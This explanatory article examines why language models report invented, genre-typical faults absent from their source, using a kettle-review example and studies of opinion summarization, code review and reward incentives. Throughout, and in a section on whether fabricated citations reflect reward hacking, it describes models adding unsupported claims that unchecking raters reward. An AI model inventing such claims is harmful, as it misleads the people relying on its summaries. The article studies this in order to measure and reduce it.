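# Why language models invent stock criticism when the source contains none

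## What counts as invented criticism and how it is measured

Stock criticism is a fault that a language model reports because such faults are common in the genre, even though nothing in the source supports the claim. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask these systems for the drawbacks of a product, the weaknesses of a paper or the bugs in code, and sometimes the source contains none. Researchers use conflicting terms for the resulting errors, including "hallucination" in work on summaries and "overcorrection" in work on code review.

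### Forty reviews of a kettle

Suppose a shopper pastes forty customer reviews of a kettle into an assistant and asks for the pros and cons. The reviewers praise the fast boil and the low noise, and none of them complains. The reviews are the *source*, meaning the text, code or data that a model receives to report on or judge. The *context* is everything the model is given at the time of the request, including the reviews, the shopper's question and any instructions from the company that runs the assistant. The question contains a *presupposition*, that the kettle has cons. There is also an *evidence gap*, a point that the user asks about and the source does not cover.

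The assistant may answer, "Cons: the cord is a little short," even though no reviewer mentioned the cord. Short cords are a common complaint about kettles, so the sentence most likely comes from the model's *prior*, meaning what its training makes it expect before it reads the source. A claim is *supported* if a reader can find its content in the source, and *unsupported* otherwise. The cord complaint is stock criticism because it is both unsupported and typical of the genre. A claim that the handle melted on the third day would be just as unsupported, but too unusual to count as stock criticism.

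A better answer is "The reviews report no drawbacks." This is an *admission of absence*, and it makes a claim only about the reviews. "The kettle has no drawbacks" would also be unsupported, because forty satisfied customers cannot establish that. The assistant might also decline all or part of the question for lack of information, which is called *abstention*. If the source does contain the answer, declining is *over-abstention*.

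If Reviewer 23 instead likes the kettle but finds the lid stiff, the assistant might write, "Many users complain about the stiff lid." This may mislead the shopper more than the invented complaint about the short cord does. It still isn't stock criticism, because a reviewer did report the fault and the assistant invented only the number of people who share it. Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022), in *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, found this error in hotel summaries, where one guest's remark about an inconvenient location became the view of "a few reviewers". They call a summary factual if its statements appear somewhere in the reviews, and faithful if it gives its limited space to the most widely shared views. When five guests call the rooms small and three call them large, "The rooms were large" counts as factual. "A pipe burst and flooded my room" does not, if no guest reported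 a burst pipe. By the same test, the complaint about the stiff lid is factual and the one about the short cord is not.

### True and still unsupported

The claim that the kettle's cord is short could be true and still be unsupported, because support depends only on what the forty reviewers wrote.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes *faithfulness* from *factual correctness*. Let R be a reference text and c a claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R provides sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It is factually incorrect only if it contains a claim that R contradicts or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful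 but still factually correct.

The choice of test can greatly change the result. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then gave the same answers to seven language models to judge. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, when the prompt favored faithfulness, but only 40 when told to judge factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's count fell only from 28 to 24, so judges also differ in how they apply the same wording.

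That criticism concerns quizzes, where truth is the goal. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right test for summaries, and the shopper asked for a summary of what these forty buyers found. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, also separates hallucination from factual error by what the text is checked against, but it counts the training data as part of the source, along with the user's input. Under that definition, the complaint about the short cord might not count as a hallucination, since it agrees with many other kettle reviews. To detect stock criticism, the source has to be limited to the forty reviews.

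### Why readers miss it

The cord complaint appears in the same list as the fast boil and has the same tone. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* that a reader cannot tell from such an answer which sentence came from the source. Checking requires opening the source, which few people do. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults who shared a month of browsing data clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025).

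A much smaller study found a similar pattern. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references were below 25% for every system, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is small, but these students were told to judge accuracy, unlike ordinary shoppers.

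Help with checking can also make people worse at it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, after deliberately making about 30% of them wrong. Participants who saw three relevant passages judged about as well as those who had the full article, but those who saw an AI-written explanation were less likely to catch the errors.

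An invented con probably also does more damage than an invented pro. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed 278 people four Amazon products with AI review summaries they had edited to be positive or negative. They estimated from a fitted model that a negative summary shown before the customer reviews lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. The negative summaries were negative throughout, so a mild remark about a cord should have a much smaller effect. When the customer reviews contradicted the summary, participants' attitudes moved strongly toward the reviews, but shoppers who skip the reviews would miss that correction.

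### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The prior comes largely from this stage. The objective has no separate term for truth or for faithfulness to a source. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a model fresh from pretraining tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including undesirable ones.

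The developers then turn this base model into an assistant. They first train it further to predict text, using examples of instructions with good responses. The early assistant InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 human-written examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and modern systems often use millions, many of them machine-made. The next step is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. When the reward is based on human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with this *reward model*. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists task-specific metrics, violations of constraints and automatic checks as other sources of reward.

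The model learns to produce whatever the reward favors. If the people who rank the answers like a balanced list and never open the forty reviews, an invented complaint about a short cord gets as much reward as a real one. After training, the shopper's request doesn't change the model's weights, so the assistant's answer depends on the context and the probabilities learned in training.

### Three measures and their opposite errors

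One measure is the share of claims that the source supports. Someone judges whether each claim follows from the source, which requires no knowledge of the product itself. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2019) used an early form of this measure in *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation*. They split machine-written review summaries into sentences and had three crowd workers rate each sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the reviews. On Amazon products, about 28% of their own system's sentences were rated not supported. In the kettle example, "the cord is a little short" would be rated not supported, and "many users complain about the stiff lid" would be rated partly supported.

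Judging is the least reliable part of the measurement. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared automatic methods with human annotations on short hotel descriptions. The best method reached a correlation of 0.67, and language models used as judges marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

An assistant can also easily get a high share of supported claims by writing less or by copying. If it leaves out reviewer 23's complaint about the stiff lid, every remaining sentence may have full support, but the shopper never hears of the one real complaint. A real fault that the model does not report is a *missed fault*. In the hotel study by Bhaskar and colleagues, a system that only copied sentences from reviews scored 3 out of 3 for factuality and 2.3 out of 5 for relevance.

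Some scoring tools penalize answers that admit to missing information. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a standard tool that computes the share of an answer's statements that the context supports, on twenty answers he had labeled by hand. It gave all twenty less than full marks, including the five he had judged clean, because it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A model tuned to such a score could learn to avoid saying that information is missing.

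The **false-alarm rate** is the share of faultless items in which a model reports a fault. Measuring it requires items known to be faultless, which are hard to find among kettles and essays but easier to find in computer code, because researchers can run code against tests. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of over 700 programming tasks and asked models whether the code met the written requirement.

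Both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are needed to tell good judgment from strictness, because a model can avoid all misses by rejecting everything and all false alarms by accepting everything. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on one set of tasks, the share of buggy programs it passed fell from 3.7% to zero, but its false-alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 74.1%.

Papers on this subject can use opposite names for the same error. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call a false alarm a "false negative". *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), on the search for security flaws in software, treats a reported flaw as the positive result and calls the same error a "false positive".

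The label "faultless" is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few incorrect programs that had passed their tests, so the model that correctly rejected them was scored as wrong. Agreement among models can't replace a test. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to be skeptics, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL.

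**The rate of unsupported claims on uncovered points** is how often the model fills gaps in the evidence. Measuring it requires knowing which points the source covers, and the surest way to know is to write or edit the source oneself. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions, mostly on immigration and study abroad, and supplied reference material for one, two or all three parts. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts in total. A judge model then judged each part separately.

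His rules are strict in ways that suit the kettle example. An added claim counts against the model even when it is true. Hedging doesn't change this, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim. The rules do allow the model to say nothing about a part the source doesn't cover. A shopper might want a stricter rule here, because a missing list of cons could mean either that the reviewers had none or that the assistant didn't check for them.

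With no instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. The rates fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence instructed the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. Because a model could reach zero by declining every question, Mohammadi also reports over-abstention, the share of covered parts left unanswered. With the added sentence, over-abstention was 0% for Claude Haiku and rose from 1% to 7% for Llama.

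This evidence all comes from one author's 30 cases, and the figures depend on which model judges the answers. Under the original prompt, Claude Haiku as judge flagged 25% of its own answers on covered parts for unsupported additions, meaning the model had the right material but embellished it. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagged 56% of the same answers. Claude Haiku's lead of ten percentage points over Llama in the share of parts handled correctly also disappeared under the stronger judge.

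## Theory: why a text predictor fills a slot that the genre expects to be full

A list of pros and cons has two slots, and published product summaries usually fill both. A model that has learned to predict such text may therefore invent a con without making a mistake by the standard of its training.

### The slot calculation

Imagine a training set of 1,000 kettles, each with customer reviews and a summary by a professional reviewer. All the numbers here are invented. The summary lists a con for 98% of the kettles. In 30% of those cases, the customer reviews mention no fault, perhaps because the professional found it in her own tests. When the summary lists no con, the customer reviews mention no fault 95% of the time.

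| | Reviews silent | Reviews mention a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary lists a con | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Summary lists no con | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 313 | 687 | 1,000 |

A perfect predictor is a model whose probabilities match these frequencies exactly. When it receives silent reviews, only the 313 kettles in the first column matter, and 19 of them have an empty slot. The predictor therefore leaves the slot empty about 6% of the time (19 / 313) and writes an unsupported con the other 94%.

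Without the reviews, the odds that the slot is full are 49 to 1. Silence in the reviews is about three times as common when the summary lists no con as when it lists one, so it cuts the odds to about 15 to 1. For the predictor to leave the slot empty half the time, either the share of summaries with a con would have to fall from 98% to 76%, or the reviews would have to be silent for only about 2% of the kettles with a listed con, instead of 30%.

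Nobody knows the true frequencies for a real model, and they depend on the rest of the context. An instruction to answer only from the reviews makes the request resemble different training text, in which empty slots may be common. That would fit the steep drop in unsupported claims that Mohammadi saw after adding such an instruction.

### Why the commonest con wins

When a kettle's reviews mention no faults, they give little evidence for one fault over another, so the prediction depends on how often each fault appears in summaries of similar kettles. Suppose that 100 of the 294 unsupported cons concern a short cord, 60 concern a hot exterior, and the other 134 are spread over dozens of faults. The predictor then gives the short cord a probability of 32% (100 / 313), the hot exterior 19% and the empty slot 6%. An assistant that picks at random according to these probabilities would list a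 short cord for about a third of the kettles whose reviews mention no faults, and one that always picks the most probable option would list it for all of them.

The lack of any mention in the reviews is stronger evidence against some faults than others. Buyers whose kettle leaks usually mention it, while few bother to write about the cord. Even if leaks were the most common con overall, the cord could still be the more likely con when the reviews mention neither. Invented cons should therefore tend to be mild as well as common.

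Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of this argument. In their model, two patterns learned in training compete to determine the answer. One fits the prompt, and the other is a "shortcut" that was more frequent in the training data. Under their assumptions, approximately,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ (frequency of shortcut pattern / frequency of correct pattern) × (confidence of shortcut pattern / confidence of correct pattern),

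where a pattern's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. With equal confidence, the kettle's odds would stay at 49 to 1, because Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two patterns. This assumption does most of the work. They note that it can fail if the model has seen both patterns together in training and learned which one matters. Many examples of silent reviews followed by "no drawbacks reported" could teach a model exactly that.

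One test question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models answer that you should walk, since short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be there too. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. In another test, models had to tell apart two similar scientists. They often chose the wrong one even when they could answer a separate question about the deciding fact. A frequent pattern can evidently override information that the model has. But these questions forced a choice between two answers, so they don't measure how often a model fills a slot that should stay empty.

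### When the reference contains more than the source

In the kettle example, the problem comes from the 294 summaries that list a con no customer mentioned. Researchers call this mismatch *source-reference divergence*. The reference is the human-written text that a model learns to reproduce.

In one training step, the model might receive reviews that never mention the cord, paired with a reference that includes "the cord is a little short." Training on this pair makes those words more probable after similar reviews. Over many such pairs, the model learns to write things that aren't in its input.

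The best-known evidence comes from models far weaker than today's. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied BBC articles paired with one-sentence summaries, which were the journalists' own introductory sentences. These sentences often contain true details that the rest of the article lacks, such as the year of an election. Annotators checked the sentences for 500 articles, along with summaries by four models trained on such pairs. They found details that the article did not support in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 73% to 79% of the models' summaries, depending on the model.

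The models had learned to add material as the journalists did, but without the knowledge behind it. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. The similar rates don't prove that the references caused the models' additions, because the study included no models trained on cleaned pairs. Divergence also can't explain everything the annotators found, because the models garbled information from the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

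Maynez and colleagues credited the idea of divergence to earlier work, some of it on generating text from tables. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) called divergence the main cause of hallucination from data. Divergence can arise because researchers pair texts automatically, or because the task itself invites additions. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models for Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the reference adds "is reasonably priced" although the source data contain nothing about price. This is stock praise, comparable to the stock complaint about a short cord. Product reviews have the same problem. In *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2021) trained models on a dataset from which they had removed every product without cons.

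Today's assistants learn from much more varied text, so a single flawed dataset matters less, but the examples that developers choose for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) still seem to matter. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a question went beyond what a model had learned, its invented answer tended to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Changing those answers to "I don't know" could teach the model to give that answer instead. By the same logic, examples in which "none reported" follows reviews that contain no criticism should teach a model to leave the slot empty.

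### Why guessing never loses

When training texts contain claims that their sources lack, a model can learn to invent such claims by imitating those texts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put more weight on how developers score models after pretraining. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

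Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model whose best guess has probability *q* of being right scores *q* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever *q* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know." Developers who optimize for such scores will favor models that guess when unsure, which is why Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers.

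The argument is convincing for exam questions but fits a request for criticism poorly, because it depends on the honest reply scoring zero. The honest reply to the shopper, "The reviews report no drawbacks," is a correct answer, not an abstention. A grader who had read all forty reviews would give it full marks and give the invented complaint about a short cord none.

The incentive to invent returns if raters don't check the reviews. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a rater who doesn't open the reviews gives 1 point to a list with an invented con and 0.6 to an honest list without one. A rater who does open them gives 0 to the invented con and 1 to the honest list. If one rater in ten checks, the list with the invented con averages 0.9 points and the honest list averages 0.64. The honest list scores higher only if more than about 29% of raters check. *On the Fundamental Limits of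 LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that real ratings have a similar bias, since human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers and model judges favor longer ones even when they contain errors.

A list of cons also contains several claims, some of which may be supported. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats a response with one falsehood the same as a response with ten.

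Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining fits stock criticism even less well, because it concerns rare facts, and complaints about short cords are common. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also assume that the training text contains only valid responses, so a model that matched it perfectly would make no errors. In the slot calculation, however, the perfect predictor invents a con 94% of the time because the training summaries already include cons that aren't in the reviews. Kalai and colleagues mention flawed training data as another source of error but don't analyze it formally.

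*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) rejects the focus on incentives and holds that hallucination follows inevitably from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cites a proof that no computable model can match every computable standard of truth. Kalai and colleagues had already answered claims of inevitability by pointing out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The proof also concerns performance across all possible inputs, so it doesn't imply that a model must fail to determine whether forty short reviews contain a complaint.

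Kalai's co-author Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Naboulsi (2026) ran a related experiment in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions and twelve versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Some questions asked for citations, which creates a slot much like a list of cons. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated ones in models with assistant training but lowered it in the three original base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect, so length alone can't explain the result.

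The experiment doesn't show that reward causes the fabrication; the paper's verdict is "possibly, but not proven." Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that assistant training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. A model that has only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked for them. Naboulsi notes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

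### A request for cons as evidence of cons

People are more likely to ask about a product's drawbacks if they have heard of one, so the question is some evidence that faults exist. Suppose shoppers ask for cons twice as often when the professional summary lists one. In the kettle example, this doubles the odds of a full slot from about 15 to 1 to about 31 to 1. The perfect predictor now leaves the slot empty only 3% of the time when the reviews mention no faults and the user asks for cons.

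Linguists call a listener's quiet acceptance of a presupposition *accommodation*. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies the idea to language models that fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

Accepting what a question takes for granted is usually sensible. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labeled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. Of the methods they tested for catching false presuppositions, those that caught more also tended to reject more true ones. In one test on cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions without consulting any documents, but it accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results to match the 13% rate, simply answering the question beat every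 one of these methods.

A developer who wants good answers on average therefore has a reason to let models trust the question. But the 13% covers questions of all kinds, and the share among requests for cons could be very different. The shopper's question is also easier to check than one about cancer. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify, which is a mistake when the evidence is incomplete. But the forty reviews are the complete source here, so if they contain no complaint, a model can correctly conclude that they report no drawbacks.

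The wording of a request can strengthen its presupposition. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. They tested 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average across all levels, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

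Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants. But their top two levels also change the task from answering a question to writing a text in support of a claim. A model might write the text because the user asked for it, whatever probability it gives to the claim. When they read 240 responses that supported false claims, they found that about 12% invented evidence outright, almost all at those two levels.

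Compliance can also override knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models overwhelmingly went along with illogical medical requests despite having the information to challenge them. A model that only treated the request as evidence that a criticism exists would write one because it was probable, while a compliant model would write one even if it gave a high probability to there being none.

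### Four explanations and how each could fail

These arguments support three explanations of stock criticism. A fourth possible explanation is that the model misreads the source. More than one may be true of the same model, but each leads to a prediction that the evidence could contradict.

According to the *genre prior* explanation, the model writes the con that training text makes most probable. Suppose a researcher takes reviews that say only "works great, love it" and changes the product from a kettle to headphones. The invented con should change from a common complaint about kettles to a common one about headphones. If the model invented rare faults as often as common ones, this explanation would be wrong.

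If *reward for guessing* is responsible, how often models invent criticism should depend on what developers reward. Developers could test this by training two copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in whether the model loses points for reporting an unsupported fault. The penalized copy should invent fewer faults when both copies are given the same reviews that contain no criticism. Equal rates would count against this explanation, provided the penalty was actually applied during training.

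If *compliance with the request* explains the invented cons, they should depend on the user's wording. Given the same reviews with no criticism, a model should invent far fewer cons when asked "Do these reviews report any drawbacks?" than when told "List the cons." If it invented them equally often, the explanation would fail. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the neutral question also doesn't presuppose that faults exist, so the model has less evidence for them.

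The remaining possibility is *failure to notice absence*. The model can repeat a stiff lid from a review that mentions it, but it has to infer a lack of complaints from all forty reviews together. *AbsenceBench* (2025) makes the general claim in its subtitle, "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing." If this is why the model invents a short cord, it should also answer wrongly when asked separately whether any reviewer complained about the cord. A model that correctly answers "no" and still lists the short cord as a con has not failed to notice the absence.

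## Studies that check summaries against their sources

In their 2021 study of product reviews, Bražinskas and colleagues measured the share of supported sentences separately for pros and cons. They built their system on BART, a language model with 140 million parameters. That is tiny by today's standards, so the system's error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The study is still useful because it compares versions of one system trained on different reviews.

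### A training set with no empty slots

The dataset covers 31,483 Amazon products, with an average of 326 customer reviews each. Each product also has at least one summary by a professional reviewer, with a short verdict, a list of pros and a list of cons. The summaries come from four websites, but BestReviews supplied more than four-fifths of them.

The professionals read customer reviews, but they also did research online, consulted expert users and tested products themselves, so a con in their summaries may not appear in any customer review. The customers were mostly happy, with an average rating of 4.32 out of 5, and the professionals' lists of cons were less than half as long as their lists of pros.

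Bražinskas and colleagues discarded every example that lacked a verdict, pros or cons, so all 26,660 training summaries contain at least one con. They then joined the verdict, pros and cons into one text, with a marker between them, and trained the model to write the whole sequence.

A model trained this way has probably learned to write a con for every product, because it never saw an example with an empty list of cons. This is an inference, since the study didn't test the system on products without complaints. In the slot calculation, the share of summaries with a con would be 100% instead of 98%, so an empty slot would remain improbable even if the reviews contained no complaints.

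### Choosing which reviews the model reads

The model couldn't process hundreds of reviews at once, so it read ten per product, chosen from up to 100. The simplest version of the system picked the ten at random.

Selecting reviews at random leaves out cons much more often than pros. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a kettle's 100 reviewers praise the fast boil and five complain about the lid. Ten random reviews will miss the praise less than 1% of the time but the complaint 58% of the time. If the professional summary mentions both, the model usually has evidence for the pro but often has none for the con, which training still pushes it to write.

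The improved version adds a *selector*, a small network that chooses the ten reviews. During training, the selector compares each customer review with the professional summary, using clues such as the words and product features that appear in both. The larger network, the *summarizer*, then learns to write the professional summary from the chosen reviews. Training adjusts the selector to favor choices that make the professional's words more probable. If the professional mentions a stiff lid, the selector should learn to pick a review that complains about it.

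A new product has no professional summary to compare with, so Bražinskas and colleagues trained a second selector to imitate the first one's choices using only the customer reviews.

### Cons had less support than pros in every version

Bražinskas and colleagues generated summaries for 50 random products and had crowd workers rate how well each sentence was supported, as in their 2019 study. The table gives the share of sentences with no support.

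| Reviews in training | Reviews in the test | Verdicts | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 25.14% | 32.28% | 70.48% |
| Random | Selected | 17.46% | 26.42% | 69.42% |
| Selected | Selected | 8.77% | 11.80% | 32.38% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. In the test, both versions read reviews picked by the same selector, but they had been trained on different reviews. The version trained on random reviews wrote unsupported cons about twice as often. Giving it better reviews in the test helped somewhat with pros and hardly at all with cons.

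In this study, using sources and references that matched better cut the rate of unsupported cons by more than half, which is good evidence that models learn to invent content from mismatched pairs. Maynez and colleagues' study of news summaries lacked this kind of comparison.

The sample is small. The published percentages imply about 100 con sentences for each version, or two per product. With that many sentences, a 37-percentage-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the one-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

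Criticism also remained much less well supported than praise when reviews were selected. Unsupported cons were 2.2 times as common as unsupported pros with random reviews and 2.7 times as common with selected ones. Even in the best version, workers found full support for 38% of con sentences and 70% of pro sentences.

Several causes could explain the remaining gap, and the study doesn't separate them. Some professional cons may have come from the professionals' own tests, and a selector can't find a complaint that no customer made. The selector used on new products may also miss the few critical reviews that exist. And the training summaries still never had an empty list of cons.

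### Words that come from the summary so far

A summarizer chooses each word using both the reviews and the words it has already written. When the reviews don't help, it can rely mainly on the words already written. Bražinskas and colleagues noticed this with details such as the range of colors, which professionals often list and customers rarely mention. Training on such examples teaches the model to predict these details from the preceding text. The researchers also found that cons were generally harder than pros to match with reviews.

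Professionals use phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers" for complaints that only a handful of people made. Selection is most likely to miss the reviews that contain these complaints, so the model learns to write "some users" when no review it has seen makes the complaint.

In one example, the system was given ten favorable reviews of a Casio G-Shock watch and produced two cons. The first was that "some owners" found the watch too small. No reviewer had said so, and one had written that it looked neither too big nor too small. The second was that "a few owners" missed features found on other models. The closest any reviewer came to this was a joke that the watch won't show the weather or email, and that reviewer called it fantastic value. The summary came from the better version of the system, which was trained with selected reviews.

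One example, a summary of feedback from ten customers about glass food containers, includes an invented fault and omits a reported one. According to the summary, the containers were on the small side, which made them "difficult to store in the microwave." One customer had wanted some larger sizes as well, but nobody had mentioned this difficulty with the microwave. The summary omitted a problem that three customers had reported, that the rubber seal came away from the lid, although one of them added that the manufacturer had since fixed it.

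Both summaries include a complaint about size that is common enough to count as stock criticism. Two examples chosen to illustrate errors can't show how often this happens.

### Giving the list of cons its own reviews

One remedy is to have the model write criticism only from text that contains some. *Large-Scale and Multi-Perspective Opinion Summarization with Diverse Review Subsets* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same Amazon data but first sorted the reviews by sentiment. Its system wrote pros only from positive reviews and cons only from negative ones.

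Choosing random negative reviews, instead of random reviews of any kind, raised the score for cons from 14.06 to 14.92 on a 100-point scale. The full system, which also ranked reviews by how informative they were and used a second stage of training, reached 16.72. These scores measure how many words a generated list shares with the professional's list, not whether the customer reviews support it. A generated complaint such as "the cord is a little short" raises the score if the professional wrote the same thing, even if no customer did.

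Sorting reviews by sentiment could still help when the cons section should be empty. If all forty of the kettle's reviews are favorable, a correct classifier finds no negative ones, and a developer could then print "none reported" instead of asking a model to write cons.

### Summaries built from counted reviews

The furniture retailer Wayfair, like Amazon, has put AI summaries of customer reviews on live product pages. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wayfair's system ties its statements to reviews it has counted. Every step ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old.

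The model reads each review separately and lists up to five *aspects*, such as comfort or delivery, labeling each as positive, negative or mixed. It then merges rare names into broader ones, such as "shipping speed" into "delivery." The system counts how many reviews mention each aspect and keeps the five most common. It then samples up to 200 reviews that mention those aspects, in proportion to how often each opinion occurs. From these, the model writes a summary of 300 to 500 characters.

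For one sofa, the counts were 21 for style, 18 for comfort, 15 for price, 12 for durability and 10 for delivery. Reviews were positive about style and comfort, mixed on price and durability, and negative about delivery. The summary reported delays and occasional damage because customers had complained about delivery. Shoppers can click on an aspect on the product page to see the reviews behind it.

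This design doesn't set aside space for cons. If customers praise all five of the most common aspects, the model has five favorable points to report and no instruction to balance them with a fault. The summaries would likely miss more faults, though. If one kettle owner in forty mentions a stiff lid, the lid probably wouldn't be among the top five aspects, so the summary would leave it out.

Boytsov and colleagues asked trained evaluators to compare 341 summaries with the roughly 50,000 original reviews. The evaluators found no errors in 285 summaries, or 84%. Most summaries had only one evaluator. Three people checked a tenth of the summaries, and their agreement was 70%. Most disputes were about whether an error was major or minor. The published counts for the different kinds of error don't add up to the remaining 56 summaries, so the breakdown is less reliable than the overall figure.

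The 84% can't be compared directly with the figures from 2021 because it counts whole summaries, not sentences. It also doesn't separate praise from criticism. Evaluators recorded whether a summary misdescribed an aspect, omitted one or distorted the overall sentiment. An invented complaint about an aspect no customer mentioned fits none of these categories well.

The sample included products with only positive reviews, the closest real equivalent of the forty favorable kettle reviews, but Boytsov and colleagues give no separate result for them. Wayfair has released the summaries for 92,000 products, along with 11.8 million reviews and their extracted aspects. Other researchers could select the products with no negative or mixed labels, read the reviews to confirm that they contain no complaints, and count how many summaries report a fault anyway.

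### Scoring support automatically

Checking summaries by hand is slow, and retailers have millions of them. *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) proposes an automatic score, developed at the Latin American retailer MercadoLibre. A language model reduces the reviews and the summary to short claims, each with a subject and a description, such as (shoes, comfortable). A second model turns each claim into a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how similar two claims are on a scale from 0 to 1.

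With *N* claims *r* from the reviews and *M* claims *s* from the summary, the two parts of the score are:

coverage = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(*r*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

consistency = (1/*M*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(*r*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Coverage is the average similarity between each claim in the reviews and its closest match in the summary. A claim that thirty customers made is counted thirty times, so common opinions have more weight. Consistency is the average similarity between each claim in the summary and its closest match in the reviews. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

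Suppose the kettle's reviews contain 40 claims that it boils fast, 39 that it is quiet and one that the lid is stiff. For simplicity, assume that two claims have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise.

| Summary | Coverage | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, quiet, stiff lid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast, quiet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fast, quiet, short cord | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

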